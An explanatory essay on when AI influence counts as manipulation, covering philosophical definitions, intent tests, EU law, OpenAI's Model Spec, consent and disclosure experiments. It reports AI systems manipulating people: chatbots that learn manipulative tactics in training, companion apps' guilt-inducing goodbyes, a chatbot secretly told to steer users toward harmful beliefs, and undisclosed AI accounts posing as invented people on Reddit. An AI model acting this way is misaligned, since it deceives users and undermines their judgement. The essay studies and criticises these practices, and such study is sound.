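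Some apparent changes in a person's values may only be random variation. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) studied ordinary people who repeatedly chose who should get a kidney. Their preferences shifted within days, but the choices alone couldn't show why. A system that treated every shift as a change of values would follow random variation, but if it ignored every shift, it would miss real changes of mind. Asking people for their reasons might help distinguish the two.

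### When the change is the whole task

A tutor, a stop-smoking app and a traffic-smoothing car can't avoid influencing people. Their designers can still allow some methods of achieving the intended result and forbid others, or define that result in advance so that the system can't change what counts as success.

The traffic-smoothing car is the easiest case, because its operator can measure fuel use without asking drivers what they want. A path-specific objective would exclude savings from forbidden effects, such as pushing impatient drivers into other lanes, which the previous section mentioned. It would calculate the saving as if the same drivers had stayed behind the car. Some drivers would still leave, but the objective would not reward the controller for making them leave.

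Separating the routes is harder for a persuasive assistant. Suppose one message raises signing by 20 percentage points, 8 from what people learn and 12 from guilt. A second raises it by 10 points, all from learning. An assistant that counts every signature sends the first message. If the designer treats guilt as delicate, the first message counts for only 8 points, so the assistant sends the second. But it would still score two equally informative messages the same if one of them also made people feel guilty. The designer would need a separate penalty for causing guilt, and would have to estimate how much of each message's effect comes from guilt.

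Restricting the ways a system may influence people also reduces how much influence its operator has. In the petition experiments, the chatbot that gave facts about the issue gained about a third fewer extra signatures than the one that combined all the strategies. This difference is a rough estimate of the loss, although the facts may have worked partly by making people feel guilty.

A goal fixed in advance can go out of date. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that widespread AI changes what words such as "honesty" and "fairness" mean in practice, so a definition that fit before a system was deployed may not fit afterward. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) simulated people with personal assistants in a changing environment. Assistants strongly aligned with fixed values could keep people from adapting, while more adaptive assistants reduced this risk. The simulations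 use simple mathematical models, so they show that the problem can arise but not how common it would be.

Operators therefore need a way to revise the goal, but Armstrong and colleagues warn that if people can modify a learning process while the system runs, it is almost certainly riggable. Operators could partly address this by taking revisions from people the system hasn't influenced. They could keep a random group of users off the system and ask them each year what it should aim for. The answers would approximate what users as a group would have wanted without the system, but couldn't show what any particular user would have wanted. And if most of a country used the system, it would still influence the group through their friends, newspapers and politicians.

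## What separates manipulation from legitimate influence

A designer who wants a petition chatbot to persuade people with facts but not with guilt is relying on some view of what manipulation is. Philosophers have not agreed on one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) separates the question of which influences are manipulative from that of when and why manipulation is wrong. An answer to one limits the answers to the other. For example, if manipulation is all influence except rational persuasion and coercion, and it is always wrong, then it is wrong to dress up for a job interview, because smart clothes on one day are poor evidence of what a person is like on other days.

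Three cases help compare the definitions. A traffic-smoothing car slows the drivers behind it without offering them any argument, and most never notice anything unusual. Few people would call the car manipulative. A shopping assistant, whose operator earns a commission on new boilers, tells a customer five facts in favour of replacing an old boiler and leaves out two in favour of repairing it. This looks manipulative, although everything the assistant says is true. A companion app answers a user's goodbye by saying how much it needs them. This looks manipulative too, even though the user can see what the message is for.

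### Bypassing reason

One intuitive view is that manipulation influences people without engaging their ability to reason. This explains why manipulation seems the opposite of rational persuasion. It also fits the imaginary case of a subliminal advertisement that makes people buy a drink without knowing they saw anything, though real subliminal advertising is probably far weaker than its reputation suggests.

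Taken literally, the definition covers almost nothing else, because people go on thinking while someone flatters them, nags them or makes them feel guilty. It arguably even leaves out the boiler assistant, whose five facts would have no effect on a customer who couldn't weigh them, and includes the traffic-smoothing car, since experienced drivers brake for a slower car with hardly any deliberation.

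A looser definition counts any non-rational influence as manipulation. This includes too much, because much moral argument consists of asking people to imagine how they would feel on the receiving end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that treating some appeals to emotion as rational would still leave us to work out which ones are manipulative, which is the question the definition was supposed to answer.

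Other philosophers say that manipulation damages reasoning instead of bypassing it. Massimo Renzo argues that a manipulator exploits people's ability to act on reasons so that they do the wrong thing, or the right thing for the wrong reason. The boiler assistant fits this account well. The car doesn't, because a slower vehicle ahead is an excellent reason to slow down and the driver responds to it correctly. The account is harder to apply when people have several kinds of reasons. A chatbot that flatters a pensioner into giving £500 to famine relief may lead her to do something she has moral reason to do but financial reason to avoid.

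A platform has to put its posts in some order and choose some default settings, but it still has to justify the ones it picks. Designers argue that because these choices are unavoidable, making them on purpose can't be manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample. Passengers in a crowded subway carriage can't avoid bumping into each other, but that doesn't excuse a passenger who uses the bumping as cover to knock a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes.

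### Hidden influence

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. A strength of this definition is that it recognizes that people can't question or resist an influence they haven't noticed. It also suits software, since users of a feed see the posts but not the ranking, and the boiler customer doesn't know about the commission.

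Nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips can be manipulative even though they are hard to miss, which is a problem for the view that manipulation must be hidden. Radim Belohrad suggests that only the manipulator's real motive has to be hidden, but a teenager who nags for a new phone doesn't hide their motive. On either version of the view, a companion app's goodbye message wouldn't count as manipulation if the user could see that its purpose was to keep them on the app.

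The definition also includes the traffic-smoothing car, because the driver behind it sees a slow vehicle but can't tell that an algorithm is slowing it to change how other people drive. A fuller definition from Susser and his co-authors, which Carroll and colleagues quote, requires the influence to exploit weaknesses in a person's decision-making. This excludes the car because, although its controller relies on the human habit of reacting late and braking too hard, it reduces the damage that weakness causes. Both the car's influence and the assistant's are hidden, so the difference between them is exploitation. A bumper sticker announcing the controller would end the secrecy, but hardly anyone would think the car was wrong without it.

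### Trickery

Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulation is an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. A belief should be true, attention should go to what matters for the choice, and an emotion should fit the situation. On this account, deception is the kind of manipulation that tries to give someone a false belief.

This covers many cases. The boiler assistant directs the customer's attention to one side of the question. The companion app makes people feel guilty about closing it when they have no reason to, assuming that a chatbot doesn't suffer when they leave. A feed that leads with the angriest political posts could be a form of trickery even if every post is accurate, because it can leave readers angrier than the facts warrant.

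The traffic-smoothing car doesn't trick the driver behind, who correctly believes that the car ahead is slow. If the car instead flashed its brake lights when the road ahead was empty, to make that driver drop back, the effect on the driver's speed might be much the same. But the car would be creating a false belief, and it would no longer seem strange to call it manipulative. The purpose is hidden in both cases, so trickery explains the difference better than hidden influence does.

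Noggle and Claudia Mills judge whether the target's mental state is faulty by the manipulator's own standards, while Jason Hanna and others use an objective standard. A campaign volunteer who sincerely passes on a false rumour manipulates voters only by the objective standard. Both approaches are hard to apply to software. The first works only if the system has a view of what is true or fitting, and the second requires somebody to decide, for example, how angry a voter ought to be.

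Noggle's account explains open pressure less well. A parent who gives in to nagging correctly believes that doing so will stop it. Charm and emotional blackmail can also work without the target making a mistake.

### Indifference to reasons

Michael Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* grants that the trickery account fits many standard cases and avoids counterexamples that seriously weaken its rivals, but argues that it "fails where it matters most". In Klenk's view, manipulators want a particular response and don't care whether their method shows the target good reasons for it, and they don't have to intend the target to make a mistake.

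Suppose the old boiler does need replacing. The five facts then lead the customer to a true belief and a sensible purchase, so the result is hard to fault. But the customer was lucky, because the assistant picked those facts to sell boilers and would have sent them even if the old one had ten good years left. What is wrong here is the assistant's indifference to whether the customer needs a new boiler. Software that sends whichever message tested best is indifferent in the same way.

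It describes the traffic-smoothing car just as well. The controller sets the car's speed according to the effect on traffic, regardless of what reasons that gives the drivers behind it. They do get a good reason to slow down, but the controller didn't set the speed to give them one.

One way to avoid this problem is to limit the account to communication. The customer takes the assistant's facts as advice and relies on someone having chosen them because they matter, whereas drivers don't treat the speed of the car in front as advice. This restriction seems reasonable, but it makes it unclear whether the account applies to feeds, because some users take the top post as a recommendation and others don't.

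### Pressure

Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes clear she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced the drug is the best choice, but takes it to stay on good terms with her. He could refuse, so this isn't coercion, but he hasn't been persuaded either. Faden, Beauchamp and King call such in-between cases manipulation.

Defining manipulation as pressure covers nagging and emotional blackmail, which defining it as trickery misses. It also fits the companion apps, since many of the people who answered the clingy farewells in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment did so out of politeness. But pressure is also common in ordinary life where no one is being manipulated. A driver approaching a slower car is under strong pressure to brake, because ignoring the car would cause a crash.

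Joel Rudinow therefore counted pressure as manipulative only when it targets a supposed weakness that will leave the person unable to resist. A companion app that plays on loneliness meets this condition. The car doesn't, and neither does the boiler assistant, which puts no pressure on anyone. Most philosophers who write about pressure claim only that it is one form of manipulation. Rudinow's final definition covers both deception and playing on a weakness.

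| Account | Traffic-smoothing car | Factual assistant with a hidden goal | Clingy goodbye |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Intuitive verdict* | *Not manipulative* | *Manipulative* | *Manipulative* |
| Bypasses reason altogether | Arguably manipulative | Not manipulative | Not manipulative |
| Damages reasoning | Not manipulative | Manipulative | Manipulative |
| Hidden influence | Manipulative, unless it must exploit a weakness | Manipulative | Not manipulative |
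| Trickery | Not manipulative | Usually manipulative | Manipulative |
| Indifference to reasons | Manipulative, unless limited to communication | Manipulative | Manipulative |
| Pressure on a weakness | Not manipulative | Not manipulative | Manipulative |

Defining manipulation as trickery or as damage to reasoning best matches intuitions about which cases are manipulative. Adding pressure on a person's weakness to the definition makes it cover nagging too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that defining manipulation as "trickery or pressure" doesn't explain why both count as manipulation. This is a serious gap in a theory, but it matters less to a designer, who can check a system for trickery and then for pressure.

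Cass Sunstein, who developed the idea of the nudge with Richard Thaler, proposes a legal right against manipulation in a 2025 book. He applies it to AI, deepfakes, nudges, social pressure and "sludge", which means making an action needlessly difficult so that fewer people take it. An example is a subscription that takes one tap to start and six screens to cancel. Sludge can wear people down without deceiving them, so a right that covers it has to cover more than deception. In earlier work, Sunstein defined manipulation as influence that doesn't sufficiently engage people's capacity to reflect and deliberate. This makes manipulation a matter of degree, and a court that enforced the right would have to decide how much engagement is sufficient. He has also argued that manipulative nudges can sometimes be justified, so the right would presumably have exceptions.

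### Manipulation without a human manipulator

Most of these accounts describe someone trying to influence someone else. But software can learn during training to influence people in harmful ways without anyone intending it, as Williams and colleagues' simulated therapy chatbot did. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, asks how to judge influence when no identifiable human intention explains it. He points out that people readily experience a chatbot's output as if an agent had produced it, even when they know better. They can therefore feel guilty about leaving a chatbot whether or not it is an agent.

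Carroll and colleagues try to make the question manageable by dividing it into incentive, intent, covertness and harm. An incentive to influence people isn't enough for manipulation, because a system may never act on it. It isn't necessary either, since a language model can learn manipulative tactics by imitating novels and web pages that contain them.

Carroll and colleagues use "intent" to mean that the system can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They make no claim about its mind or moral status, and they hold its designers responsible either way. They discuss a definition from Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner, under which, roughly, an agent intends an action if it performed the action, could have done something else, and had no better option according to its own goals and model of the world. This is hard to apply to a language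 model, because its goals and model of the world can rarely be inspected.

Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues (2024) offer a causal test of whether an agent intends a particular effect of its action. Roughly, the agent intends the effect if some other action would have served it at least as well if that action were guaranteed to produce the same effect.

The first petition message from the previous section is worth 20 percentage points, 8 from learning and 12 from guilt. The second is worth 10, all from learning. If people were going to feel the guilt whichever message they got, the second message would be worth 10 + 12 = 22 points, more than the first message's 20, and an assistant that maximises signatures would switch to it. Guilt was therefore part of the reason for sending the first message, and the assistant intended it. If the first message also annoys people without affecting whether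 they sign, the annoyance is only a side effect, because the first message would still win by 20 to 10 if people were going to be annoyed anyway.

The test doesn't require the assistant to feel or understand anything, but someone has to know how the assistant would behave in situations that didn't happen. This is easy in this example and difficult with a large chatbot. The test also doesn't distinguish manipulation from other intentional influence. The traffic-smoothing car intends to change how other people drive, because its reward depends on the fuel they burn, and it would have less reason to keep a gap if they were going to drive smoothly anyway.

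Carroll and colleagues see problems with both including intent in the definition of manipulation and leaving it out. Nobody agrees on how to measure intent or how much of it is enough. But without it, the definition would cover a system that happened to use a covert and harmful tactic once while trying random actions.

The philosopher Marcia Baron takes a middle position on whether manipulation requires intent. She argues that people can manipulate without being aware of any intent to do so, as long as they aim at a result and are reckless about how they get it. This standard could apply to the operator instead of the software, so a court wouldn't need a theory of machine intention to use it. For example, a companion-app company that keeps whichever farewell message tests best is reckless in this sense if it never asks why that message works.

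Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it. They argue that people who know about an influence are being persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. The clingy goodbye is a problem for this view, because users can notice it and dislike it without being coerced, since they can still close the app.

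Judging harm requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, which brings back the previous section's dispute over the right baseline. The lack of harm is also all that keeps the traffic-smoothing car from counting as manipulative, since the car has an incentive to influence other drivers, intends to do so and does it covertly. If it delayed the drivers behind by a minute, it would meet all four conditions, yet it would seem inconsiderate rather than manipulative. Apart from covertness, the four conditions leave out how the influence works, which the trickery and pressure accounts tried to describe.

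### Judging the method or the result

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study with 10,101 participants, distinguishes two kinds of harm from manipulation. Process harm is the wrong of undermining someone's ability to deliberate, and in the paper's account manipulation always involves it, even when the attempt fails. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt changes the person's beliefs or behavior in a way that is bad for them.

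Outcome tests and process tests for manipulation can give different results. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, people stayed 82 seconds longer after the chatbot said it had "one more thing" to tell them than after a neutral goodbye. If the message worked that well every day, it would take up about eight hours of a user's time a year. It would probably pass an outcome test, since losing a minute or so a day is a small harm and some users may enjoy the chat. But it would fail a process test if the operator chose it because curiosity stops people from acting on a decision they have already made.

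The tests can also disagree the other way round. Suppose an assistant gives a customer a complete and honest account of a risky investment, and she buys it and loses her savings. The result is terrible, but nothing was wrong with how the assistant influenced her. An operator that judged its assistants only by their customers' losses might stop them from giving honest advice about risky choices.

Akbulut and colleagues give practical reasons to use both tests. Before release, a developer can reliably observe what a model does, but not what will happen to the people who use it. Researchers also can't ethically cause serious harm in an experiment to see whether a model is capable of it. But in their experiments, how often the model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how far it changed people's beliefs and behaviour, so the process test may not be enough on its own.

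Klenk adds that a system with a good purpose, such as improving someone's health, can still use manipulative means. An outcome test is likely to miss this because good results leave little harm to detect.

### A law and a company's rules

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans manipulative systems only if they meet conditions on both method and outcome. To be banned, a system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, or exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. It must also distort people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues describe the Act as defining harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes, but the ban also requires that the system use one of these methods.

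Under the EU AI Act's ban on manipulative systems, the distortion of behaviour can be either the system's aim or its effect, so regulators don't always have to prove intent. Carroll and colleagues note that in financial law, market manipulation has to be intentional in the United States but not in the United Kingdom. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025 count psychological and financial harm as well as physical injury, and they leave lawful persuasion outside the ban.

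Because the ban requires significant harm, it does not cover ordinary advertising or traffic-smoothing cars. It probably doesn't cover the "one more thing" message either, at least for a typical user. A therapy chatbot that encouraged a mentally ill user to take drugs would be much more likely to fall under the ban. The article also counts harm to groups, so many small losses might add up to a significant one, but a regulator would have to argue that.

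OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave contain no such threshold. Its public *Model Spec* (2025) commits the company not to allow its models to be used for targeted or scaled manipulation or for undermining human autonomy. OpenAI revised the document in October 2026, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) found these red lines unchanged. The new version is built around five values, including human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

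Agency in this sense is a process standard, closest to the view that manipulation damages reasoning. A passage that Mowshowitz quotes applies it to well-meant influence. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can mention that they might regret it and help them think it over, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what they will eventually decide as a decision they have already made. Expecting the person to be grateful later therefore doesn't excuse manipulation.

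It is less certain how far the standard protects anyone. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most of the rules are defaults that users and developers can change, and that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases.

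Suppose a health insurer runs a stop-smoking coach and tells it to exaggerate the risks, and a smoker quits as a result. Article 5 would probably not apply, because quitting did him no significant harm. OpenAI's rules count against the coach, since honesty is another of the five values. Now suppose the coach instead picks the most frightening true facts and leaves out the reassuring ones. This is what the boiler assistant did, but for a much better purpose. The agency value seems to count against this too, though less clearly, and the former smoker may well be glad the coach did it.

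## Who can authorise the steering of whom

What an operator may do to a target depends on whether the target asked for the influence, merely uses the operator's product, or has no dealings with the operator at all. A trainer does nothing wrong by shouting at a gym member who hired him to shout, but he would wrong a stranger by doing the same. Similarly, a smoker whose coach shows him only the most frightening facts might have agreed to this if asked first, and his agreement would change how we judge the coach.

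### People who ask to be steered

A commitment device is a way for people to restrict or penalise their own later choices. In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (2010), the economists Giné, Karlan and Zinman offered smokers in the Philippines a savings account whose balance would go to charity if a urine test after six months showed nicotine. Only 11% accepted, but smokers who got the offer were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than a control group, and the difference remained in surprise tests at 12 months.

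*Randomized Trial of Four Financial-Incentive Programs for Smoking Cessation* (Halpern, French and colleagues, 2015) offered some American smokers about $800 for quitting. Others could get the same total, but $150 of it was their own deposit, which they would lose if they didn't quit. About 90% of those offered the plain reward accepted it, compared with 14% of those offered the deposit program. Many people who want to quit evidently don't want to be held to it. An operator therefore can't assume that everyone who downloads a stop-smoking app has agreed to a strict coach, and has to ask users how strict the coach should be.

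Suppose a smoker asks for an AI coach that keeps going even if he begs it to stop, and on Friday night he tells it to leave him alone. Many people would say the coach should follow his considered wish, the one he would hold after calm reflection with the facts in front of him. But the coach can't easily tell which wish that is. Friday's message might come from a craving, or he might have realised that the coaching is making him miserable. A company that earns money from continued use also has a reason to blame every request to stop on a craving.

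One workable rule is to let a smoker choose a waiting period when he signs up for coaching. With a 24-hour wait, a request to stop the coaching that he makes during a craving lapses unless he repeats it the next day. If he really has changed his mind, he gets only one more day of messages. A month's wait would protect his original plan better, but it would leave him with a month of coaching he no longer wants. Some requests, such as an order to stop using his medical data, should take effect at once because delaying them wouldn't help him quit.

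His permission also covers only what he understood when he gave it. A coach that learns from experience may discover that shame works better than encouragement, and "strict" doesn't obviously include shame. If he went further and told the coach to say whatever works, true or not, he would have reason to doubt every figure it gave him.

### Users and the operator's goal

Someone who joins a social network to see friends' photographs hasn't asked the company to maximise the time they spend there. Their consent covers that goal only if they have been told what the system is designed to achieve, have a real alternative, and have a working way to opt out.

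A statement that the company uses data "to personalise your experience" fails as notice, because it leaves out what the personalising is for. A company may not know in advance which methods its software will learn, but it knows which number it is training the software to increase, and it can tell users that. Users also have a poor choice if they must either accept everything or lose contact with their friends. Even when they can opt out, some of the system's effects can remain. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X, people who switched off the algorithmic feed kept seeing the political accounts they had followed while using it. A more complete opt-out would list those accounts and offer to unfollow them.

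Clicking "I agree" does almost nothing to authorise a system to change a user's behaviour. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch invited 543 students to join a made-up social network. Three-quarters skipped the privacy policy, and the rest spent an average of 73 seconds on a text that would take about half an hour to read. The terms of service included a clause that gave the company the user's first-born child as payment, and 98% of the students missed it. Careful reading would have helped them only a little, because users can't negotiate such terms.

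### Facebook's emotional-contagion study

The best-known dispute about this kind of consent began with *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014). For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 people to test whether emotions spread between users who never meet. Software classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one word from a list. For one group, each positive post had a 10% to 90% chance of being hidden each time the user viewed the feed. A second group had negative posts hidden in the same way, and control groups had posts hidden at random.

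People who saw fewer positive posts used slightly fewer positive words in their own posts, about one fewer per thousand words, and slightly more negative ones. People who saw fewer negative posts changed in the opposite direction. These effects are tiny, and the words people post are only a rough guide to how they feel. But the effect on people who were already depressed may have differed from the average, and the paper describes no attempt to exclude them.

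The paper argued that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's data policy when they opened their accounts. The journalist Kashmir Hill then reported in *Forbes* that the policy did not mention research until May 2012, four months after the experiment.

Nobody outside Facebook had to approve the experiment. Two of the researchers had ties to Cornell University, whose ethics board decided it didn't need to review the work because Facebook had collected the data for its own purposes. *PNAS*, which published the study, later added an expression of concern. The journal accepted that a private company didn't have to follow the US rules for research on people, but said that Facebook's methods might not have fully respected informed consent and the right to opt out.

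Facebook's defenders replied that the company changes its ranking all the time, and that testing a change on some users is better than imposing it untested on everyone. Meyer, Heck and colleagues give this argument some support in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (2019), which found that people often disapprove of an experiment comparing two policies even when they would accept either policy for everyone. But the argument defends experimenting on users more than it defends influencing them through the feed. If users never agreed to let Facebook influence their moods for a week of research, they hadn't agreed to the same influence for commercial purposes during the rest of the year either.

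### Notice and choice in European law

The European Union's Digital Services Act makes some of these conditions legal duties. Article 25, which Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces, forbids online platforms to design interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise seriously impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. It exempts practices that EU consumer or data protection law already covers, including much ordinary online selling.

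Two other articles deal with ranking. Article 27 requires all online platforms to give users basic information about how their recommender systems work (Verfassungsblog, 2023). Article 38 requires very large platforms (at least 45 million monthly users in the EU) to offer at least one version that doesn't use profiling, the automated analysis of personal data to predict what someone is like or will do.

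Both duties are weaker in practice than they sound. Platforms have to explain their ranking in their terms and conditions, which few people read. The version without profiling doesn't have to be the default, and most of the X users whom Gauthier and colleagues recruited were on the default feed. That version may also be no less inflammatory, because a feed that showed everyone the day's angriest popular posts would use no profiles and would therefore comply.

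The European Commission proposed a further law, the Digital Fairness Act, on 11 November 2026. It isn't in force. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, have yet to take positions on it, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), and the rules would apply only 12 months after the law took effect. EUbusiness's *New EU rules on consumer fairness to protect consumers online* (2026) reports that fines in large cross-border cases could reach 6% of a company's worldwide turnover.

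Article 10 of the proposed EU Digital Fairness Act would extend the ban on manipulative interfaces from platforms to every business that deals with consumers online. It would also blacklist ten designs, including repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the proposal counts continuing to use a service as a consumer decision. A companion app that answers a goodbye with "one more thing" might therefore break the law even if the user never pays for anything.

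The proposal is milder about features such as autoplay, endless scrolling and streaks, for which companies would mainly have to provide an off switch. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, writes in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that the Commission considered requiring companies to switch such features off by default, but rejected this partly to avoid disrupting business models. She expects a repeat of cookie banners, where companies made refusal tedious and people blamed the law. She also cites the Commission's consultation, in which 58% of respondents who wanted EU action on addictive design preferred to opt in. That figure leaves out everyone who didn't want action or didn't respond, so it can't show what most users would choose. Her objection doesn't depend on it, though, because someone who doesn't use an off switch hasn't necessarily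 agreed to the feature.

Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, trace manipulative design to business models that depend on engagement and to companies' advantage over users in power and information. If they are right, a law that relies on users to find the right setting leaves their protection to the side less able to provide it. This matters most for people who are in a poor state to make decisions. The proposal recognises that personal circumstances can make someone vulnerable, which Sibony and colleagues welcome, but only if those circumstances are grave enough to impair judgement. Someone who talks to a companion app because she is lonely may not meet that standard.

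### Does disclosure weaken the influence?

Experiments suggest that defaults still influence people who have been told about them, although operators sometimes argue that they can't give notice because the influence would stop working. In *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged* (Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues, 2015), people filled in a hypothetical advance directive, a form that records which treatments a person would want if they became too ill to say. One answer was already selected. The researchers told some people about this beforehand and others afterwards, with a chance to revise their answers, and the default still influenced what they chose. *Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?* (Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar result with real donations to climate protection. Telling people that the default might influence them, what it was for, or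 both, didn't significantly reduce its effect.

Labeling text as AI-written also seems to do little to make it less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some people were told that an AI had written it, some that a human expert had, and some saw no label. The messages moved opinions by almost 10 percentage points on average, and the labels made no significant difference.

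Such a label shows who wrote a message but not what the sender wants. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested a much fuller disclosure. Its interface, DISARM, interrupts a conversation after the chatbot's third reply to warn that the chatbot may be manipulative. It also tags each manipulative reply as emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Users who click on a reply see the relevant phrase highlighted, with the name of the tactic, how it may be working on them, and the hidden goal it may serve. A summary keeps count across the whole conversation.

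The researchers recruited 488 people to ask a chatbot for advice on a subject such as managing money. The chatbot had secret instructions to steer them towards a harmful belief, and about half of the participants had DISARM. Everyone rated the belief from 0 to 100 before and after:

| | Without DISARM | With DISARM |
|---|---|---|
| Average shift towards the harmful belief | 15.3 points | 3.3 points |
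| Trust that the chatbot had good intentions (1 to 7) | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| Increase in confidence in one's own rating | 11.2 points | 10.7 points |

This is strong evidence that a detailed warning can protect people from a manipulative chatbot, at least during a conversation. People's intention to act on the advice also fell, but less than their trust did. Most people didn't confront the chatbot. They challenged its motives in fewer than 5% of their messages, and in 40% they simply carried on the conversation.

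Every participant talked to a harmful chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether the same warnings would also make people reject good advice. Smith and colleagues cite earlier work in which disclosure backfired, with some people giving biased advice too much weight after a warning and others feeling more pressure to follow advice they distrusted.

DISARM also took its tags from the chatbot's own plan, which listed the tactic it was about to use. A real user wouldn't see that plan. When the researchers tried to identify tactics from the text alone, two of them agreed only moderately, and an AI classifier barely agreed with either. For now, a warning this precise requires the operator's cooperation, which an operator that sets out to manipulate people won't give.

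If an influence still works after people are told about it, they may be content with it or unable to resist it. The default experiments can't fully separate these explanations, but contentment or indifference is more likely because people could easily change the selected answer. When disclosure removes most of the effect, as DISARM did, the operator can hardly claim that people would have agreed had they known.

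### Publicity and self-judgement

An operator that hasn't asked people can still consider whether they would object. In *Nudge* (2008), Thaler and Sunstein adopt a publicity test from the philosopher John Rawls, which rules out any policy that a government couldn't or wouldn't defend openly to its own citizens. The traffic-smoothing car passes easily, but the assistant that sells boilers fails, because the company would lose the sale if it announced that it had left out the two reasons to repair the old boiler. The test takes little effort, and an operator can apply it before anyone comes to harm.

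The test is less useful against people who sincerely believe they are right. Facebook's researchers described their experiment in a scientific journal, so they evidently thought they could defend it, but many users were still furious. The test works better if the operator presents its defence to some of the people it plans to influence and listens to their response.

Thaler and Sunstein also hold that a nudge should make people better off "as judged by themselves". This stops an operator from imposing its own idea of a good life. The test works well for a tool like a satnav, where the driver picks the destination and the device only suggests a route. The economist Robert Sugden objects that people often have no settled preference for a nudger to discover. Someone who wavers between cake and fruit may not have an underlying preference for fruit, and a planner who claims they do may be describing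 the planner's own preference.

Surveys can show which nudges people accept in general. Reisch and Sunstein, in *Do Europeans Like Nudges?* (2016), asked people in six countries about 15 of them. Majorities approved of most, including calorie labels and campaigns against smoking. Support was much weaker for subliminal messages in cinemas and for defaults that took people's money for a cause unless they objected. People seem to dislike influence that they can't notice or that takes something from them without their say. But a majority's approval of a policy doesn't mean that each person it affects has consented to it.

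Asking people afterwards has a different flaw because, as noted earlier, the influence itself may have produced their approval. Suppose 30 of 100 users would have approved of a persuasive coach in advance, and 80 approve after using it. Some of the extra 50 may have learned that the coach was good for them, while the coach may only have persuaded the others that it was. A survey would count both groups as approving. Sabour and colleagues found that most people rated even manipulative assistants as helpful, so an assistant can get high approval while giving bad advice.

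As with revisions to a system's goal, better evidence would come from people the system hasn't influenced, such as former smokers who quit without the coach. The operator could also ask its users again six months after the coaching stops. Their answers would no longer reflect enthusiasm that depends on daily encouragement, though they would still reflect the coaching's lasting effects, which matter most.

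### Undisclosed AI on Reddit

On r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a comment changes their mind, they award it a "delta". Researchers from the University of Zurich secretly used AI accounts there to test how persuasive language models are outside the laboratory. Over about four months, the accounts posted 1,783 comments and earned 137 deltas, or about one for every 13 comments, according to The Decoder. A delta doesn't show whether the person kept the new opinion.

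Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the posts were written as if by invented people, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. For some comments, the researchers first had another model guess the original poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts. The researchers falsely told that model that the users had given informed consent.

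The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment after it ended, and the moderators told the forum's members in April 2025. The forum had 3.8 million members, according to *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025). The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's ban on AI comments but defended the study. They said the subject was important enough to justify the study, that disclosure would have made it unfeasible, and that they had checked every comment for harm.

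The university's ethics commission formally warned the lead researcher, but at first it called the risks minimal and declined to stop publication. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that after Reddit's chief lawyer threatened legal action, the university said that it was investigating and that the results would not be published.

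These people had asked for someone to change their minds, which is the researchers' best argument. But they had asked other members, under rules that excluded AI, and they had not agreed to be persuaded by false testimony. Someone who reads "as a rape victim, I think..." gives the argument weight because of the experience behind it, and here that experience was invented. The accounts also harmed members who never encountered them. Sarah Gilbert, who studies online communities at Cornell, asked whether people on the forum would still trust that they were talking to humans.

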